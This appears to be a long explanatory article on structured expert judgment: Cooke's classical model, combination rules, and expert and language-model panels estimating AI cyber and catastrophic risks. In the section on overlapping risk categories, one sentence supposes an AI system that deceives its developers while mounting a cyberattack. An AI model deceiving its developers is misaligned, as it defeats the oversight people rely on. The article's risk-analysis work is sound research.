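In the classical model, experts answer about ten test questions from their own field as well as the questions the organiser cares about. They don't know the answers to the test questions, but the organiser does or soon will. For each question, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The organiser then gives more weight to the experts who did well on the test.

Cooke, in *Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, sets out the formulas. The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert's probabilities are right, 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5% quantile, 45% between the 5% and 50% quantiles, 45% between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and 5% above the 95% quantile. The gap between these shares and the actual ones is:

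$$D = 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

$N$ is the number of test questions, $s_i$ is the share of true answers that fell in bin $i$, and $p_i$ is the expected share. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score $C$ is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a gap of at least $D$ by chance. Cooke calculates this probability from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. This is only an approximation when there are as few as ten questions.

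If an expert answers ten test questions and the true answers fall 0, 5, 5 and 0 across the four bins, $D$ is 2.1 and the calibration score is about 0.55. If they fall 4, 1, 1 and 4, eight of the ten true answers lie outside the expert's 90% ranges, which should have contained nine of them. $D$ rises to 27.3, and the score drops to about 0.000005. Experts also can't get the highest score by giving very wide ranges, because a 90% range should miss one time in ten. An expert whose true answers fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 has one miss and scores 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the expert with none.

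The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, plus a margin at each end. On an ordinary linear scale, the information in one answer is:

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the fraction of the background range that lies in bin $i$. The expert's information score is the average over all the test questions. If the background range is 0 to 100, an expert with quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one with quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The true answer affects this score only when it extends the background range, so an expert can score highly on information and still be badly wrong.

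An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, as long as the calibration score reaches a cutoff $\alpha$:

$$w = \begin{cases} C \times I & \text{if } C \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } C < \alpha \end{cases}$$

The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The analyst picks the cutoff that gives this forecast the highest product of calibration and information scores on the test questions.

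Calibration affects this product far more than information does. Suppose the expert who scored 0.55 on calibration always gave the wide ranges from the last example, and the one who scored 0.000005 always gave the narrow ones. Even with no cutoff, the first expert would still get about 20,000 times the second's weight. Narrow ranges therefore help only when experts are about equally well calibrated.

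Of the three protocols, this one penalizes overconfidence most, since overconfident experts lose most or all of their influence. Experts face little group pressure because they answer separately and don't have to reach a consensus. But they also have less chance to correct one another's mistakes, so the interviewer has to catch any misunderstandings.

The weights can be very uneven. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed 33 studies, and in 12 of them the performance-weighted combination was identical to the best single expert's estimate. Cooke says that experts with zero weight have not been rejected, because a smaller group already captures what they contributed. But Baret and colleagues warn that performance weights can alienate experts.

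### Means, medians and odds

All three protocols need a rule for combining the final answers, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the protocol. Suppose three experts put the chance of an accident at 2%, 10% and 50%. The table shows the combined estimate under three common rules, and what it would be if the most optimistic expert said 0.1% instead of 2%.

| Rule | 2%, 10%, 50% | 0.1%, 10%, 50% |
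|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.6% | 4.6% |

Calculating the geometric mean of odds starts with dividing each probability by the probability that the event doesn't happen. This turns 2%, 10% and 50% into odds of 0.0204, 0.111 and 1. The cube root of their product is 0.131, which converts back to a probability of 0.131 / 1.131 = 11.6%.

The mean makes sense if you think one of the experts is right but can't tell which. Each then has a one-in-three chance of being right, and the mean is the probability you should act on. It also gives weight to a worried minority, which is useful when the harm would be severe. But high answers dominate the mean. The expert who said 50% contributes 16.7 of the 20.7 percentage points, and the result would barely change if the optimist said 0.1% instead of 2%.

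The median is a good choice for large surveys, where some people misread the question or answer carelessly. With three experts, it discards much of the information in their answers. If the most worried expert moved from 50% to 99%, the median would stay at 10%.

With the geometric mean of odds, the step from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as the step from 1% to 10%. That suits rare events, if the experts have thought carefully about the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. Another advantage is that if all the experts learn the same new fact and agree on how strongly it points one way, the result is the same whether they update before or after the organiser combines their answers. But one careless answer of 0.1% can greatly lower the combined estimate, and a single answer of 0% makes it 0%, whatever the other experts say.

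No rule for combining answers is right for every purpose, and here the choice can double the estimate from the same answers. Organisers should therefore choose the rule before they see the answers, and publish each expert's answer so that readers can try a different rule.

Combining ranges is harder. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) call averaging the ends of experts' ranges a common and severe mistake. In their example, one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as the originals and which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead spreads the result between 0 and 11. Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of their 33 studies, forecasts made by averaging the ends were so badly calibrated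 that they failed a standard statistical test.

Hemming and colleagues averaged the ends of their experts' ranges, so the two schools disagree here. The argument for averaging the ends is that averaging the distributions of well-calibrated experts who disagree gives a range that is too wide. But most experts in Cooke's data are badly calibrated, which weakens that argument. Averaging the ends does less harm when the ranges overlap, and an IDEA discussion can clear up some of the misunderstandings that keep them apart.

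The same problem affects single best guesses. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few very high answers pulled it up, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the equally weighted distributions. Asking experts for a full range is therefore useful even if you only want one number.

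### How well have the protocols worked in other fields?

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi around 2000. Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of separate first answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary group discussions five times, less accurate once and tied twice. However, many of the experiments used students answering almanac-style questions, such as the length of a river. A student who is far off can learn a lot from the group's median, but specialists forecasting something new may all share the same wrong assumption, which feedback from one another won't correct.

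For the reef study, Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people, of whom 76 completed the first round and 58 the second. The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight groups and compared their forecasts with later monitoring data. They could not check one of the 14 questions, on stranded turtles, because the agency changed how it collected the data. The group averages almost always beat individual participants, and accuracy improved after the discussion. In the second round, 45 of the 58 participants changed at least one answer, unlike the OECD's computer scientists. The researchers found no clear sign that participants' backgrounds predicted how well they did.

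Every group in the study held a discussion, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from talking and how much from a second look at the questions. A better test would give some groups the same extra time without any contact between members. A US intelligence forecasting tournament that began in 2011 provides supporting evidence. About 150 people in it used IDEA on questions about world events, and most of those who answered at least four questions had better Brier scores after discussion, but this comparison can't separate the two effects either.

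The classical model has the largest body of data, partly because every study tests its experts. Cooke lists 49 studies from 2006 onwards, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 140 of the 530 experts, or 26%, were calibrated well enough to pass a standard statistical test at the 5% level. Most panels included one or two who passed, and the best expert's calibration score was generally at least 10,000 times the worst expert's. The method's critics question whether ten test questions are enough to identify the good experts.

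### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Giving every expert the same weight takes less work than using performance weights and avoids offending anyone. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did better in 32 of 33 studies, but this is weak evidence because they set the weights on the same questions they used for the comparison. A stronger test is how the weights do on new questions, or "out of sample". The true answers to the questions of interest rarely arrive in time, so researchers hold back some of the test questions, set the weights on the rest, and score the combined forecast on those they held back.

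Colson and Cooke recount that early results were mixed. In 2008, Robert Clemen held back one question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weights did better in nine of them, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng did the same with 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but they found no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40 studies.

Cooke argues that testing performance weights by holding back one question at a time is biased against them, using the example of a coin. One expert says it has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is a sensible 50%. If a researcher holds back one of the tails, the remaining tosses include more heads than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast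 gives tails only a 32% chance. The researcher then scores that forecast against the held-back tail. Holding back a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always favour the expert who gave the held-back result the lower probability.

The example is convincing about the direction of the bias, though it doesn't show how large the bias was in Clemen's data. Later studies held back more questions at once, and performance weights did better:

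| Analysis | Questions held back | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke (2008) | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke (2017) | 20% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues (2020) | 20% | 42 of 49 studies |

If performance weights and equal weights were equally good, the chance of performance weights winning at least 42 of 49 comparisons would be less than one in five million. But winning here means having a higher product of calibration and information. On calibration alone, equal weights did better out of sample, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weights made up for this with more information, about twice as much in the 2017 analysis, which roughly corresponds to a range half as wide.

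The choice of weights therefore depends on what the estimate is for. Someone deciding how high to build a flood wall may prefer the wider and slightly more reliable range from equal weights, while someone comparing two policies may find that range too wide to be useful and accept some extra risk of error to narrow it. The data can't be used to determine which of them is right, and the formula that multiplies calibration by information has a particular trade-off between reliability and narrowness built into it.

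There are other reasons for caution about performance weights. With ten test questions, holding back 20% means only two are used for scoring. The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 test questions, seven experts each went from none of the weight to all of it depending on which three questions the researchers held back. In another study, on surgery in San Diego, performance weights did worse however many questions the researchers held back. Most of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and people who have worked with him. Colson and Cooke say that some other teams' software gave results that didn't match the standard program. That may explain part of the disagreement, but an independent replication would help.

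Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts whose answers came from random members of the panel. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average calibration score would beat 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others, at least on the test questions. They also treat the result as evidence against equal weights. That doesn't quite follow, because ten questions could be too few to measure the differences well even if they are real.

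Performance weights seem worth trying when the test questions closely resemble the questions of interest and at least one expert does well on them. In Colson and Cooke's data, the out-of-sample advantage of performance weights was much larger in panels whose best expert passed the calibration test. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst could use equal weights when performance weights fail on the held-out questions.

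### Why are good test questions hard to write for AI?

A test question has to come from the experts' own field and have a definite answer that they don't already know. Experts who do well on it should also be more likely to do well on the questions of interest. Cooke and colleagues say that writing such questions requires studying the subject in depth, even in established fields, and that for the 2018 ice sheet study, agreeing on the best set of questions often took longer than coming up with them.

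To test experts who are forecasting AI progress over the next year, an organiser could ask for the top score on a benchmark in six months' time or a chip maker's revenue next quarter. It is much less clear what such a test would measure if the experts are forecasting when HLMI will arrive. Someone who follows benchmarks closely may do well on the six-month question by extending a trend line, but a forecast for 2050 depends on whether the trend will last. The ice sheet experts had a similar problem because they were forecasting sea level rise far into the future, but the organisers could at least test them on measurements of the same physical process.

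Questions about the past are an imperfect test of forecasting skill. An organiser could ask how much computing power went into training a particular model, but anyone who has read the relevant report would be answering from memory, and an employee of the company might already know. If the expert has to estimate, the question is a useful test of whether their ranges reflect their uncertainty, but not of whether they can forecast decades ahead.

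The answers to AI questions also tend to be correlated, but the calibration score treats the test questions as independent. If AI progress is faster than expected in one year, scores on most benchmarks will be higher than expected. An expert who misjudged the overall pace could then miss eight questions out of ten because of one mistake and get almost no weight, while another could do well on all ten because of one lucky guess. Spreading the questions over several years and different subjects, such as chips, investment and regulation, would reduce the problem, but the study would take longer and the questions would be further from what the organiser wants to know.

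For long-range AI forecasts, there is little basis for giving one expert five times the weight of another. Organisers could still use a test to show experts how narrow their ranges are before they answer the main questions, or to exclude those whose ranges almost never contain the true answer. If organisers do weight experts by performance, they can also publish the equally weighted result so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on the test.

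## How have expert panels been used to put numbers on AI risk?

Researchers use expert panels in two main ways to estimate how much harm AI could do. They can ask directly how likely each kind of catastrophe is, as a team at MIT did with 272 experts in late 2025. Or they can split one kind of harm into parts, ask about each part, and calculate the total, as the research organisation SaferAI did with nine cybersecurity experts that year. Asking directly can cover many kinds of harm, but readers can't easily tell how the experts reached their numbers. Splitting a harm into parts makes the reasoning easier to check, but it takes so much work that SaferAI used language models instead of people for most of its estimates.

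### Splitting a cyberattack into parts

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In an earlier methodology paper, Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method. They kept a few that were common, realistic and likely to become more harmful with AI.

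In each model, the expected loss per year is the product of four factors:

$$\text{expected annual loss} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is how many attacks each one attempts per year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack.

The team divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 things attackers try to do, such as getting into a network or stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every step in the model does, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each step. If attackers can try two methods for a step, the model uses the chance that at least one works. For example, independent methods that work 30% and 20% of the time give a combined chance of 44%.

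The team first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, using police and government data, security companies' reports and case studies. An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test this review, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities given to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and smaller errors might be harder to spot.

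### Following one factor through

The next step was to estimate how each factor would change with the ability of the attackers' AI. The team measured ability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. For each factor, the team picked the more relevant benchmark and selected five of its tasks, from easy to hard. It then asked what the factor's value would be if a given task were the hardest that the attackers' AI could solve more than nine times out of ten.

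Human experts did this for only one of the nine models, in which a moderately skilled criminal group holds a small company's data to ransom. The team invited 43 experts, and nine took part. Every expert had to give 50 estimates per round (five tasks for each of ten factors), each with a range and a written reason. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters ran the online workshop between the two rounds.

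One of the ten factors was the size of the ransom. In the baseline, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. *Scalable Delphi*, a later reanalysis by Lorenz and Fritz (2026), reports the panel's first-round answers. The median stayed at $550,000 for an AI that could solve only the easiest task and for one that could solve the second, then rose to $578,000, $632,000 and, for the hardest task, $750,000. The typical expert thought very capable AI would raise ransoms by about a third, perhaps because it could help criminals find more valuable data.

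Each expert also gave a range, which the team turned into a probability curve. For amounts such as ransoms, the average of this curve is:

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $m$ is the best guess, and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest values that the curve allows. Suppose an expert's best guess is $750,000 and the limits are $550,000 and $1.25 million. The average is $800,000, which is higher than the best guess because the range extends further upwards. If the upper limit were $950,000, the average would fall to $750,000, although the best guess had not changed.

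To combine the estimates, a computer picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times to get a range of possible annual losses. Because each run uses only one expert's values, the high estimates of an expert who thinks AI will help attackers at every stage are multiplied by one another, not by a sceptic's low ones.

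### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss compared with no AI. The increase was largest for phishing. In some models the increase came mainly from more attacks, and in others from more successful or more damaging ones.

The estimated loss fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. These estimates came from language models playing experts, which explained that current AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. They lowered several factors a little, and multiplying these decreases together had a large effect on the total. But part of the fall is probably an artefact, because the simulated experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. As in the ransom example, cutting off the top of a range lowers the average even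 when the best guess stays the same.

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some of this difference is to be expected, since a probability can't exceed 100% while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. Some answers also look like mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks. Lorenz and Fritz found that the experts left 13% of the boxes for written reasons blank. Some experts probably lost patience with the tedium of giving 50 estimates twice.

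Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could say which ones they disagreed with. That is a reasonable use of the models, but experts can't do this if they see only the total without the estimates behind it.

### Asking 272 experts directly

The MIT study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, covers 24 categories of risk, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and the concentration of power. Experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries answered in three Delphi rounds in late 2025. The team published the results in June 2026.

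For each risk, the experts estimated the chance of different levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, once assuming "business as usual" and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations". GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, describes these mitigations as reasonable and cost-effective. The highest level of harm, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable, such as severe damage to democracy.

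Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks were still above 10%, and all 24 were above 5%. The table combines individual risk figures from Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* and NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. Where neither article gives an exact figure, the table shows what can be inferred from the study's other results, including the finding that mitigations lowered every risk, which the trade publication IDM reported.

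| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | Above 10% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | Above 10% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | Above 10% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 10% or less |
| False information | 12.8% | 10% or less |
| Environmental harm | Above 12% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Above 11% | 11% |

Mitigation seems to help with some risks much more than others. The panel expected it to lower the risk from competition between AI developers by at least 6.6 percentage points. If false information has the fifth-highest probability under business as usual, as NDTV Profit's ranking implies, environmental harm has a probability of at most 12.8% in that scenario, and mitigation lowers it by less than one percentage point. The experts may have thought that cheap measures would do little about AI's use of energy and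 water.

Each expert also had to name three top concerns. IDM reports that the most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have got about 12.5%. The experts agreed more about responsibility. They considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

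### What does a 21% chance of catastrophe mean?

The definition of catastrophe covers both a million deaths and $100 billion in damage. A million deaths would be among the worst disasters in modern history, but Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime alone already does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An expert who expects AI to make cybercrime somewhat worse over five years could therefore reasonably predict a catastrophe without expecting anyone to die. The 21% figure for weapons and cyberattacks doesn't separate the probability of deaths from that of financial losses.

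Adding the risks together would also be a mistake because the categories overlap. A cyberattack by an AI system that deceives its developers, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a cyberattack. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But if every catastrophe also fell under dangerous capabilities, the total would be only 21.5%. According to GlobeNewswire, the researchers warn against combining the figures into one.

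Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech and a co-author of the study, says in the press release that people would consider risks this high intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. This is a fair comparison of what society accepts, but the numbers have different origins. US rules require that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely happen less than once per billion flight hours. Engineers can test parts and count failures to check whether a design meets that standard, but nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes.

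The choice of experts matters too. GlobeNewswire describes the 272 panelists as specialists in assessing AI risk. Such people know the arguments best, but they probably chose their field partly because they were already worried. Averaging 272 answers gives a more stable estimate than averaging nine, but it does little to correct a bias the experts share.

### Replacing the experts with language models

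Estimating one cyber model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI didn't ask people to estimate all nine. Murray and colleagues instead gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and asked it to answer as each of them. Before answering, Claude had to analyse the benchmark task, estimate AI's effect and reassess its confidence. The team used only one round because a second made little difference to the estimates' quality in early trials. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

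We can compare the simulated experts with a human panel in only one of the nine models, the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiplied, so in some comparisons the human panel's increase in total risk was more than ten times as large. In the other eight models, the estimates of AI's effect come only from the simulated experts. If their quantities are also too low there by human standards, a human panel's estimates of the increase in risk would be much higher.

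This doesn't prove that the humans were right. According to Murray and colleagues' methodology paper, the simulated experts' stated reason for their lower estimates was that Cybench consists only of competition puzzles. A system that solves all of them might still struggle in a real company's network. Human experts may have overestimated how much skill at puzzles matters.

Lorenz and Fritz simulated the whole Delphi process, with language models playing both the five experts and the organiser. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Nobody can look up the true chance that a future attack will succeed, so the researchers tested the panels on known benchmark scores. They hid one AI system's score and asked a panel to predict it from the other systems' scores.

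The predictions correlated strongly with the true scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with coefficients between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

But the test was narrow. It used only a single round, so it could not show whether feedback between the simulated experts helps. The correlation on BountyBench was high partly because AI systems find it much easier to fix vulnerabilities than to discover them. When the researchers compared systems only within the same type of task, the average correlation fell to 0.71. Predicting one AI system's score from those of 19 others is also very different from predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the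 time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human panels from three earlier studies. In the first, two groups of cybersecurity experts had estimated the chance that someone could develop malware with AI's help, and their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one group, and Claude Opus 4.1 came within 12.8 points of the same group. Because the human groups were so far apart, a model could easily agree with one of them, so it is hard to tell how much that agreement means.

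In the second study, SaferAI's ransomware panel, the simulated panels again came close to the human medians for probabilities. The next table gives the second-round medians for the two factors on which they differed most, assuming AI that can solve the hardest benchmark task. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Panel | Criminal groups | Attempts per group per year | Total attempts per year |
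|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The two language models gave very different numbers, and their written reasons don't explain the gap, since both mention the same limits on attackers, such as law enforcement and a crowded ransomware market. Claude Opus 4.1 also gave much higher numbers than the human experts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower ones in SaferAI's own trial. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that language models are generally cautious, or to raise all their estimates to correct for caution.

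In the third study, climate scientists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both simulated panels had medians of around 65 millimetres, about half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two language models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, the simulated panels agreed with the human experts most on questions close to existing data and least on questions about the distant future.

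### Does a long chain multiply errors?

If a model multiplies ten factors and each is 20% too high, the result is about 6.2 times the correct value (1.2 to the power of 10). If each factor is instead wrong by 20% in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8. Errors that affect every estimate, such as a shared belief that AI is more useful to criminals than it really is, are therefore the bigger danger.

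The estimated chance that an attack succeeds can also be too low. If five steps each have a 60% chance of success, multiplying them gives 7.8%. But a group that completes the first step is probably skilled, so it may have a 90% chance at each of the other four. The correct answer would then be 39%. Murray and colleagues try to avoid this problem by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. This works if attackers must complete the steps in order and if the experts remember the condition each time they answer.

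Murray and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. The models don't connect the number of attackers with the chance of success, though more criminals would presumably try an attack that is more likely to work. They also leave out routes to success that the team didn't think of. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, which probably makes the total too low if a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. The authors recommend modelling such extreme losses separately.

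Most of these simplifications make the risk look smaller, but a shared belief in AI's usefulness would make it look larger, and we can't tell which effect is stronger. Better evidence about one factor wouldn't resolve the uncertainty, because the team found that all four main factors contributed similarly to it.

They argue that people find smaller questions easier to answer, and that splitting the question up shows where experts disagree and which steps defenders should make harder. They also admit that too much detail can do harm, because each expert may imagine a different version of the attack, so they stopped dividing a step once an expert could plausibly estimate it. Experts who answer a direct question still have to combine several factors, but they do it in their heads, where nobody can check the calculation. For example, an expert in the MIT study who gave cyberattacks a 21% chance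 of causing a catastrophe had to weigh how many attackers there would be and how much damage they would do.

### Is agreement after feedback just conformity?

The ransom question is an unusually clear case because we know which reading was intended. The worksheet listed a 30% payment rate and an average payment of $550,000. It didn't make clear whether the experts should estimate the average among victims who pay ($550,000) or the average across all successful attacks ($165,000). The human experts used the first reading, as SaferAI intended, but four of the five imaginary experts in each simulated panel used the second.

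One of the imaginary experts played by Claude Opus 4.1 correctly answered $575,000 at first. After seeing that the panel's average was $254,000, it lowered its answer to $275,000 and explained that it had been an outlier. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the one expert who had read the question correctly kept its answer and suggested that the others had misunderstood. The feedback therefore made the first panel less accurate and didn't correct the second. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every imaginary expert's first answer was within 6% of $550,000.

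People also move towards the group. On the researchers' measure, disagreement within the human ransomware panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55 after discussion, while for Claude Opus 4.1 it fell from 0.49 to 0.19. Some of the human change may have come from good arguments, but it's hard to tell. The experts mentioned the panel's average in only 0.6% of their written reasons, compared with about half for the language models, but people may not notice its influence or may not want to admit it.

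Lorenz and Fritz recommend that users ignore how closely a simulated panel agrees at the end. They consider the spread of first-round answers and the differences between language models better signs of uncertainty. The same advice seems sensible for human panels. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if the other experts are equally well informed, and found that only some did. They note that this check doesn't measure accuracy, since the whole group may be wrong.

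The experts in the MIT study varied in their choices of top concerns, which suggests that three rounds didn't produce a false consensus about priorities. Their probability estimates could still have moved towards the average. The data from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* are online, which should help other researchers check whether they did.

### Does a simulated panel only repeat its training data?

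A language model might predict a benchmark score correctly because the score was in its training data. Lorenz and Fritz checked for this in several ways and found that the models had clearly not just memorised the answers. Two of the three benchmarks came out after the training data of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ended. For the third, Cybench, they asked the models to recall the scores without any other information. The average errors were 18.9 and 13.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 when the models were given other systems' scores. For Cybench results published after the training data ended, the errors were slightly higher, at 5.3 and 6.7 points.

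The researchers also hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks. The correlation on Cybench then fell from 0.97 to −0.22, and most of the improvement came back when they revealed the systems' names. They take this as evidence that the panels respond to relevant information, since a panel can make a better guess when the name identifies a newer model from a strong developer. But the predictions also depend heavily on the language model's existing information about those systems, and it may have much less about criminal groups, who rarely publish their results.

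The sea level study came out before the models' training cutoff, so their training data may have included it. But the models' estimates for 2050 were only about half the published ones, so the models don't seem to have reproduced the study's figures.

The evidence that a simulated panel contains five independent opinions is much weaker. In the ransomware study, first-round answers differed by an average of only 2.4 percentage points when the same language model played different imaginary experts, compared with 4.8 points when different models played the same expert. After feedback, the gap between experts shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models hardly changed. In the malware study, replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's estimates by no more than 3 points on average. Giving copies of a model different roles, such as malware analyst and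 compliance officer, seems to add little variety.

Many of SaferAI's nine human experts had probably read the same threat reports, but they have also worked on different incidents, some of which they may never have written about. A language model can't supply this unpublished knowledge, which was one of the main reasons to ask experts. Using several language models would add some variety, though they learn from much of the same text.

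Simulated panels are more convincing as a way to prepare or update a study. They revealed that the ransom question was ambiguous, and a team could use them to find such problems before asking people. When Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 newer ice sheet measurements, its estimates of sea level rise fell by 11% to 28%. A human panel would have had to meet again. The researchers don't claim the new estimates are more accurate. Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI ransomware study, so a test by an unconnected team would be useful.

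### Can anyone check the estimates?

Human and simulated panels can agree and both be wrong. Murray and colleagues therefore want to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, and then compare the predictions with the results. They also suggest checking predictions against security companies' records. One of their ransomware models predicts that each criminal group will attempt many more attacks once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, and the increase should be large enough for these companies to notice.

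Even then, it would be hard to establish what caused any change in the number of attacks. Attackers change their methods, defenders respond, and new AI systems come out while researchers are still collecting data on the old ones. A rise in attacks would support the model's prediction without showing that AI was responsible. If attacks didn't rise, better defences could be the reason.

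## What do mass surveys of AI researchers measure?

Mass surveys send the same questionnaire to thousands of AI researchers to find out how common a view is among them, which a small panel of experts on cyberattacks or AI risk can't show. The best-known example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It gives a fairly good picture of what published AI researchers think and how their views are changing, but it is a much weaker guide to when advanced AI will arrive, because changing a question's wording can move the group's answer by decades.

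### Who receives the survey?

AI Impacts invites every author it can reach who recently published at certain venues, rather than judging who counts as an expert. In 2022 it used NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, which brought the number of invitations to about 20,000. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) checked whether adding these venues affected the results, and found that NeurIPS and ICML authors had very similar opinions to the full sample.

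*FAQ* (Grace, 2025) reports that AI Impacts pays respondents $50 and that reminders roughly double the response rate. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on risk wouldn't affect whether they took part. To keep the survey to about 15 minutes, AI Impacts shows most questions to only a random 5% to 50% of respondents. On average, 96% of those who saw a standard question answered it, though some critics assumed from the small numbers of answers that people had skipped questions.

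AI Impacts published the December 2024 round in September 2026. According to Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian business news site, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. It then dropped 23% of the responses because they came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Grace had earlier criticised a rival survey partly for dropping 20% of its responses, but AI Impacts had a good reason to exclude people who didn't belong in the sample. If those people answered about as often as everyone else, the response rate among the right people was still about 10%.

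The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Portfolio.hu. The last two columns give the year by which the group sees a 50% chance of each milestone.

| Round | Responses | Response rate | HLMI | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
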